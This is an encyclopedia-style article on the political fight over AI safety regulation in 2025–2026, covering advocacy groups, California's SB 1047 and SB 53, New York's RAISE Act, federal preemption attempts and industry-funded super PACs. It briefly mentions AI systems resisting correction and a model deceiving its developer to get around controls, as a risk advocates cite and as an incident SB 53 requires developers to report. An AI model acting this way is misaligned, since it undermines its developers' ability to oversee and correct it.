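# Industry political spending and attacks on AI safety advocacy in 2025

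## AI safety advocacy, its funders and its opponents at the start of 2025

AI safety advocacy is organised work to secure laws, standards or company practices that reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. In the United States it grew quickly after 2022, from a small research community into a lobby with its own nonprofits, donors and friendly legislators. In 2025 it met organised opposition. Investors and executives in the AI industry set up election funds to fight regulation, White House officials accused safety-minded companies and donors of spreading fear for their own ends, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. The safety side also raised political money. Bond and McDaniel reported in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that by June 2026 supporters and opponents of AI were putting tens of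 millions of dollars into the midterms. It is harder to establish how far the opposition constrained what safety organisations did and whom they worked with.

### What safety advocates fear and ask for

Advocates worry that companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work, before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably do what their makers intend. A system with slightly wrong goals might resist correction, and a capable enough one might succeed. Advocates also worry that people will use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, a danger even if the system obeys its user perfectly.

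In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of computing's Turing Award, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman and Hassabis were among the people best placed to build the AI it warned about, and critics have questioned their motives ever since. The statement proposed no policy. Its aim, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to open up discussion.

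In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Most proposals since then have been milder, and would require developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, test models before release, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all included some of these measures. Some advocates still want to halt development. Opponents tend to call all these advocates "doomers", a disparaging name for people who think advanced AI may cause catastrophe.

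Other campaigners were working on AI before the safety lobby arrived, and many of them distrust the lobby. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, describes safety and ethics as largely parallel tracks of research. Safety research deals with very capable systems, deception and existential risk, while ethics research deals with present harms and the reproduction of social bias. A commentary in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Data & AI Ethics* dismisses existential risk as largely "a bugbear and a distraction" from harms such as biased models and the psychological injuries of the gig workers who clean up training data. Safety advocates usually answer that work on one harm does not prevent work on another.

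These groups want different things from legislatures. A civil rights group may ask for audits of hiring software, a union for limits on automated management, and a parents' organisation for age checks on chatbots. Such rules apply to thousands of firms that use or sell AI, while safety bills have mostly covered the few companies that train the largest models. But all these campaigns have an interest in states being free to pass AI laws, which gave them a reason to work together once that freedom came under threat.

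### Companies, campaigners and officials

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab, with Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. By December 2024 it was worth $157 billion and was planning to become a for-profit company outside the control of its nonprofit board, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI's nightmare* (2024). Musk, who had left and started a rival, xAI, was suing to stop the change. Former OpenAI staff, including siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of putting more weight on safety. Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI for customers. It has supported some regulation of the AI industry.

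Among the nonprofits, Encode began in 2020 with an AI ethics cause, as a youth campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. By 2024 it was a co-sponsor of SB 1047. The Midas Project is a small watchdog that checks whether AI companies keep their public safety promises. The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark in 2014, organised the 2023 pause letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former Oklahoma congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington. Much of the field's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

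Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI start-ups, was on the other side. It had campaigned against SB 1047, arguing that heavy rules would crush small developers. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election.

In December 2024 Trump chose another investor, David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had been chief operating officer of PayPal, and his firm, Craft Ventures, owned part of xAI. He later attacked the safety movement, but Goldman found earlier posts, which he reportedly deleted, in which he had called OpenAI's mission to create AGI unsettling and its possible success "a reason for concern". Musk, then close to Trump, had signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047, and Tegmark hoped that Musk's influence would bring stronger safety standards. Goldman thought it difficult to predict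 what Sacks and Musk would push for. That winter, an alliance between the new administration and at least some of the safety movement still looked possible.

### Effective altruism and the fall of FTX

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford, notably Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and among people in the United States who compared charities by results. Early on, its members favoured cheap, well-tested measures such as malaria nets.

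Effective altruists' way of ranking causes led them from malaria nets to AI. They ask how large a problem is, how few people already work on it, and how much an extra dollar could achieve. With eight billion people alive, a grant that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, before counting anyone not yet born. Longtermists, the effective altruists who hold that future generations matter as much as the present one, count those people too, which makes the figure enormous. In the mid-2010s hardly anyone was paid to work on AI safety, so an extra dollar also seemed likely to achieve a lot.

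This calculation depends on the one-in-a-million figure, and no trial can measure a grant's effect on the odds of extinction the way trials measure the effect of malaria nets. Once the stakes are large enough, the calculation also favours acting at almost any probability, and many people distrust it for that reason. People can fear advanced AI without accepting any of this reasoning. Hinton and Bengio became worried after careers spent developing neural networks, and someone who cares only about people now living has reason to act if the risk is more than tiny.

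The movement's most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who had adopted its idea of getting rich to give the money away. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and financed a charitable fund that supported AI safety among other causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw deposits that his trading firm had already used. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

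Grantees lost promised money, but the damage to effective altruism's reputation lasted longer. MacAskill and other leading figures had publicly associated themselves with Bankman-Fried. Critics could now say that a man who claimed to calculate the greatest good had reasoned his way into theft, and the movement had trouble showing that its ideas played no part. Bankman-Fried had also been among the largest donors of the 2022 elections, and a super PAC he funded had spent heavily to support Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. People who later wanted to portray AI safety as the project of a rich and secretive network could point to a convicted donor. As an argument about AI policy, this is guilt by association, since the fraud has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, but it worked well enough that many people in the field stopped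 calling themselves effective altruists.

### The change of government

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Goldman quotes Sacks, then a private investor, as complaining that American AI had owed its success to "a completely free and unregulated market for software development", and that this had "just ended".

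Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, directed Sacks and two other White House advisers to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order, and to help draw up an AI action plan. The new order applied mainly to the government, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. Biden's order had put few binding rules on companies, so revoking it freed them from little more than a reporting duty. Safety advocates lost influence in the executive branch, and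 with it the most obvious route to national rules.

Vice President JD Vance explained the new outlook to an international audience at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The series had begun in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, but Vance opened by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, a line that The Washington Times (2025) and many others quoted. He argued that it would be won by building power stations and chip factories.

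In the full speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance makes four points: American AI should remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry as it takes off, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. His examples of bad regulation were European, chiefly the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported the speech as a rebuke to Europe. Vance also allowed that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window". Hodges's approving column, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025), kept that qualification, but most retellings drop it. The speech is therefore hard to read as an attack on American safety groups, but Vance did say that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". That claim is the core of the charge of regulatory capture (a regulated firm steering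 regulation to serve its own interest) that Sacks brought against Anthropic eight months later.

### How money reaches elections and lawmakers

American law limits how much a person may give to a candidate but not how much that person may spend independently. In 2025 and 2026 an individual could give a candidate for Congress $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), a chart from the Federal Election Commission, which enforces these rules. Primary and general elections count separately, so the usual total is $7,000.

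Super PACs grew out of the other half of that principle. In January 2010, in *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend their own funds on independent election advertising. Two months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow* that the government could not cap gifts to committees that only spend independently, now known as super PACs. Under the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, these committees may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, but may not give candidates anything, whether in cash, in kind or through coordinated advertising.

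A super PAC buys independent expenditures, which the FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines as communications that expressly urge the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate and that the spender makes without consulting any candidate or party. These advertisements need not mention the issue the donors care about, so a super PAC whose donors want light AI regulation may attack a candidate over immigration or taxes.

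The commission decides whether spending is independent by looking at who paid, what the communication contains, and what contact the spender had with the campaign. If a candidate requests an advertisement or helps choose its audience or timing, the advertisement is coordinated and counts as a contribution. The exceptions are wide, though. A super PAC may use anything that a campaign has put on its public website. It may also ask candidates where they stand on legislation, so an AI-focused super PAC can question politicians about AI bills before deciding whom to support. The commission has also allowed candidates to coordinate with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing, a loosening of the rules that the Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) criticises. Federal contractors, including AI companies with federal contracts, may not make independent expenditures.

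On 30 June 2026, during the midterm campaign, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The ruling made parties more attractive to donors, but Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues expected super PACs and politically active nonprofits to stay popular (*NRSC v. FEC*, 2026).

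Those nonprofits take their names from sections of the tax code. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a 501(c)(4) group, or "social welfare" organisation, may make lobbying its main activity and may also do election work, provided that is not its main activity. It reports large donors to the tax authorities, but the public generally does not learn their names, as Chung explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). Super PACs must name their donors, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4) group, the filing may show only the group, not that group's own donors.

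Charities under section 501(c)(3) can receive tax-deductible gifts but face tighter rules on political activity. They may not campaign for or against candidates, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of their work. Because "substantial" is vague, most charities other than churches and private foundations can choose a numerical test, which the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* lays out. The test allows a charity to spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 on lobbying, then 15, 10 and finally 5 percent of further spending, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, while one that spends $100 million may spend $1 million, or 1 percent. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25 percent tax on the excess. Chung notes that nonpartisan research does not normally count as lobbying, nor does testimony that a legislature has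 officially requested.

These rules affected the two sides unequally. Much of the safety field consisted of charities that relied on philanthropic grants and could not spend any money on elections. Investors and venture capital firms could give unlimited amounts to super PACs. Wealthy supporters of AI safety could do the same with their own money, or fund 501(c)(4) groups, but at the start of 2025 they had built nothing on that scale for AI.

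### Preemption

With the White House unfriendly and Congress yet to pass a general AI safety law, advocates looked to the states, while their opponents looked to preemption, the doctrine under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) explains that Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room, or where a state law makes it impossible to obey federal law or obstructs its purpose. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it made that purpose clear, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

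Supporters of preemption want uniform rules for companies that sell nationwide and believe federal agencies have more expertise. Opponents want states to be able to experiment and think state governments answer more directly to voters. For AI, much depends on what Congress would put in place of the state laws, which could be very little. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it gave up federal control of fares and also barred states from regulating them.

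## The state AI laws and the attempts to block them

In the states, safety advocates and their opponents fought mainly over three bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Legislators weakened all three bills, and Republican leaders in Washington tried several times to block such state laws altogether.

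### SB 1047 and the threat of jail

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Outside researchers have estimated that training GPT-4 took about a fifth as many operations. The bill also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

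Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. It had to publish the protocol, minus trade secrets and other sensitive details. It had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check the identity of any customer who used enough computing power to train such a model.

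The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same conduct would be a crime for a person. If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing cost $1 billion, the first penalty could reach $100 million.

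The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Brookings examined this claim among misrepresentations of the bill. It grew out of a clause in an early version that required developers to state before training, under penalty of perjury, whether a model could have hazardous capabilities. Lengerich, a critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, objected that perjury makes sense for statements about the past but not for predictions about a general-purpose technology.

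That was a fair complaint about the drafting, but it does not make the jail claim true. As Brookings explains, perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing it is false, and a founder who fails to foresee a misuse has not lied. Few startups could have spent $100 million on a single model anyway. Wiener's later amendments removed the criminal liability. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published by From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, acknowledged this but complained that the fines could still bankrupt a small company. The bill that reached Newsom required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance, and its enforcement section listed only civil remedies.

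Opponents had better arguments about open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) cannot control what others do with it. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, argued that the bill would hurt open-source work by making developers liable for those uses, and that it rested on little evidence. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener in August that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's global lead in AI.

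The campaign against the bill was large and public. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes letters that Meta and Google sent to lawmakers, and The Nation (2024) reported in mid-August that no major AI company supported the bill. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is". The bill still passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The National Venture Capital Association then urged Governor Newsom to veto it, in a letter dated 12 September (NVCA, 2024) on behalf of hundreds of investment firms and the companies they fund.

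In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill applied to models based only on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that left them out could give the public a false sense of security. Taken at face value, this is a reason to regulate more models, which the venture capitalists did not want. Newsom also appointed a group of academic experts to advise on frontier AI, and the legislature later cited the group's principles in the opening findings of SB 53.

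### What changed in SB 53

Wiener's second bill dropped the duty of care and relied on disclosure. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with SB 53 and the two main versions of New York's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100m in computing | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500m in annual revenue | Developers with a frontier model and over $100m in total training compute | Same as SB 53 |
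| Size of harm | Mass casualties, or $500m in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn in damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1bn in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
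| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |
| Protection for staff who report risks | All employees | Staff responsible for safety risks | None | None |

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it uses outside evaluators. Because each company writes its own framework and the state may fine it for breaking the promises it makes there, it has some reason to promise little. However, the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires any company that significantly changes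 its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The two bills also set different rules for reporting incidents. SB 1047 would have required a report when someone stole a model's weights and the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, while SB 53 requires one only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Most of SB 53's other reportable incidents also involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

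SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 in a few respects. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the public may never see. A company can also be fined under SB 53 for failing to publish a document, whereas SB 1047's largest penalties depended on harm or an imminent threat. But the fines are small for companies of this size. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum fine for a first violation is a hundredth of what SB 1047 would have allowed.

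The revenue threshold also excludes a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing. Such a laboratory could train a very powerful model without having to publish a safety framework or being subject to the civil penalties. It would only have to give the state a basic transparency report and incident reports. SB 1047 would have covered it because that bill's threshold was based on spending on computing.

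Legislators weakened SB 53 in September 2025, in the last weeks of the session, by removing a requirement for audits from 2030. That start date was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis of the earlier version by the California State Assembly. The earlier version also set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, which the final bill tightened to 50. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

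### The RAISE Act before and after Hochul

New York's bill began closer to SB 1047. The first draft of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), by Senator Andrew Gounardes, appeared on 27 March 2025. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The draft required yearly outside audits, protected employees who reported serious risks, and set penalties at 5 percent of a developer's computing spending on its frontier models, rising to 15 percent for later violations.

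The sponsors amended the bill twice in early June, and both houses passed it on 12 June, according to the legislative record on Open States. The version that the New York State Senate passed dropped the audits and employee protections. It also replaced the percentage caps on penalties with fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million, which lowered the maximum for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on computing. The amendments made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what somebody else did with its model. The March version required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely, while the June version also required the harm to be a reasonably foreseeable consequence that the developer could have prevented. The bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

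In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to change it afterwards through chapter amendments. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, these can range from technical corrections to major revisions. Hochul proposed major revisions, which City & State (2025) called "a complete rewrite". She initially treated the proposal as her best offer, but the legislators would not accept it, and the two sides compromised only in December. She signed the June text on 19 December on the understanding that new language would replace it.

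The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) published in January, repealed the June text and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. She had objected in her December signing memorandum that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

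New York nonetheless went further than California in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers must register with the office every two years, disclose their main owners if they are privately held, and pay for its operating costs. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that some safety advocates still thought the changes had considerably weakened the act.

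### Which changes came before the super PACs

Leading the Future, the super PAC network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and others, launched in August 2025. The amendments to SB 1047 and Newsom's veto came about a year earlier, and New York's legislators dropped audits and employee protections two months before the launch. Wiener never put a duty of care in SB 53, so its absence also predates the launch. Leading the Future's money therefore can't have caused any of these outcomes, but lobbying by the same investors may well have caused some of them. Those investors had been writing letters and running public campaigns since at least the summer of 2024.

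Legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 within weeks after the network launched, too soon for the network to have had much effect in California. New York had already dropped audits without any super PAC involved. Ordinary lobbying is the simpler explanation for both changes.

The December rewrite of the RAISE Act is harder to assess. Accounts of the negotiations point to lobbying. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Gounardes's office, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), complained of "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Copying a law that California had already enacted also let Hochul answer the complaint that every state was writing different rules. Fear of hostile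 advertising could still have made her more cautious, since she faced an election in 2026 and Leading the Future had by December publicly named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

The first attempt to block state AI laws nationally also came before the super PACs. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the tax and spending bill that contained much of Trump's programme. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Its exceptions were mainly for general laws that treated AI like other technology and for laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May.

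The Senate was using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass by simple majority but excludes provisions without a real effect on federal spending. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. State officials from both parties and a broad coalition of advocacy groups objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions and then abandoned it.

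In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the provision was lost once Blackburn had withdrawn, and its supporters had little to gain by defending it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, a Republican Senate had refused to suspend state AI laws. The industry had no dedicated election fund at the time, and Leading the Future appeared less than two months later.

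House Republican leaders tried again in November to block state AI laws, this time through the defence authorisation bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so members who dislike one provision find it hard to vote against the whole. Trump called for a single federal standard to replace what he called a patchwork of state rules. By early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had conceded that the defence bill was not the right place for the measure, and Congress passed the bill without it.

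Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also told Sacks and another White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, to prepare a legislative proposal for national rules that would override conflicting state laws but leave certain subjects, including child safety, to the states.

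An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, because preemption requires authority from Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has made this argument against each federal move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Skadden warned clients that the Justice Department might challenge the act. The order could still discourage legislatures from passing AI bills if they expect a lawsuit or a loss of funds.

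### The case for one national rule

A frontier model is the same product in every state. If California sets rules for how a company must test and document a model, the company will probably follow them everywhere, even though voters in Texas or Ohio had no say in them. If several large states set different rules, the company has to satisfy all of them. Each new law brings its own definitions, deadlines and regulator, and legal fees take up a much larger share of a ten-person startup's budget than of Google's. Supporters of preemption add that a federal agency could see classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks, and could hire the few people able to test these models properly.

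The argument about small companies is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act than against other state laws. Both apply only to developers that train models at very high cost, and their main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model would be more affected by laws on automated decisions, such as Colorado's, which Trump's order criticised by name. The moratorium would have suspended both kinds of law.

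California's and New York's frontier laws also conflict very little. They define a critical safety incident the same way, so a developer that reports within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* predicts that the alignment will ease compliance for companies that operate in several states. Both laws also let state officials accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. Complying with two similar laws is still more work than complying with one, and the work would grow if ten more states passed their own variations.

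Opponents of preemption argued in 2025 that Congress had nothing to put in place of the state laws. The moratorium set no federal safety standard. It would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53 for ten years and left no one else to require a safety framework or an incident report. Supporters of the defence-bill attempt had no finished standard either, and the December order only asked for a proposal. Some supporters replied that companies would accept federal duties only if they gained relief from state laws, so preemption had to be part of any deal. That prediction was reasonable, but it did not justify suspending the state laws before a deal was reached.

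### Congress and the states at the end of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered such a deal in a 269-page draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Its audit requirements went further than either state law, so the objection that preemption would leave a regulatory vacuum no longer applied to every proposal.

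House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. These critics objected to the terms of the exchange because the states could not step in if the federal protections proved too weak.

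Senate negotiators discussed a stronger version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between the majority leader, John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design products to try to prevent catastrophic risks, and would allow the government to block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Both provisions were close to the parts of SB 1047 that California had given up two years earlier. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

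By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place, six months after she co-sponsored a draft that would have frozen them. Obernolte had not formally joined the new bill. Each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft and had one Republican backer.

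None of these proposals had become law. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the dispute over state powers had reached the courts, where Colorado's law had become the test case. SB 53 had been in force since January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

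## How the pro-AI super PACs were built, funded and used

Andreessen Horowitz had supported the moratorium on state AI laws. Within two months of the Senate's vote to drop it, the firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were backing a new super PAC called Leading the Future. They modeled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used in the 2024 elections, and one of Leading the Future's two leaders also worked for Fairshake.

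### Fairshake's method

The Intercept (2026) reported that Fairshake's money came from Andreessen Horowitz and two crypto companies in which the firm had invested, Coinbase and Ripple Labs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up a very large sum, punished candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked, and spent freely on allies and possible allies in both parties. It spent through separate Republican and Democratic affiliates, so candidates could accept help without sharing a brand with the other party.

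Fairshake became known for two races in 2024. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat who lost a Senate primary to Adam Schiff, and it helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was sceptical of crypto. How much it affected either result is uncertain. Porter finished a distant third, and Trump carried Ohio by 11 points, so Brown might have lost anyway.

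But the method works even if the money did not decide those races. A member of Congress with no strong view on crypto will win few supporters at home by voting for strict rules. If that vote also brings even a small risk of $10 million in attack ads, the easy choice is to leave the industry alone. The fund has to attack only a few people, as long as everyone else knows it has money left. Unspent cash is therefore part of the threat, and a group of this kind has good reason to announce a large total early.

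Support for likely winners has a different purpose, which is to give the fund friends in Congress and a high success rate to advertise. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Molly White (2026), a writer who tracks the technology industry's political money, pointed out that the crypto and AI groups had a perfect record in the 2026 midterms only in contests that were never in doubt. Wins in safe seats are poor evidence that the money moved voters, though the politicians may still be grateful for the support.

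### Leading the Future and its party arms

Leading the Future registered as a super PAC on 15 August 2025 and launched publicly later that month as a $100 million network. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) profiled its two leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt. Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt had been Mitt Romney's digital director and ran Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm whose clients included the Republican National Committee. Besides OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, the early supporters were Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

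The group planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law at the time. In its launch statement, the group opposed policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or delay AI's benefits, and promised to oppose politicians who supported such policies.

Leading the Future also said it would back candidates committed to a "national regulatory framework for AI". NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site, called this phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. That description fits the 2025 proposals better than the 2026 federal drafts, some of which contained real duties for developers.

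Leading the Future, the central super PAC, collects money and passes it to two arms. American Mission, registered on 20 August 2025, supports Republicans, and Think Big, registered on 15 October, supports Democrats. Their websites carry nearly the same mission statement with the party's name changed. Leading the Future itself had bought no election advertising by early June 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). It sent each arm $5 million in December 2025, another $5 million in February and $10 million in the second quarter. A state committee, American Mission Florida, supported the Republican congressman Byron Donalds for governor using only money from Leading the Future.

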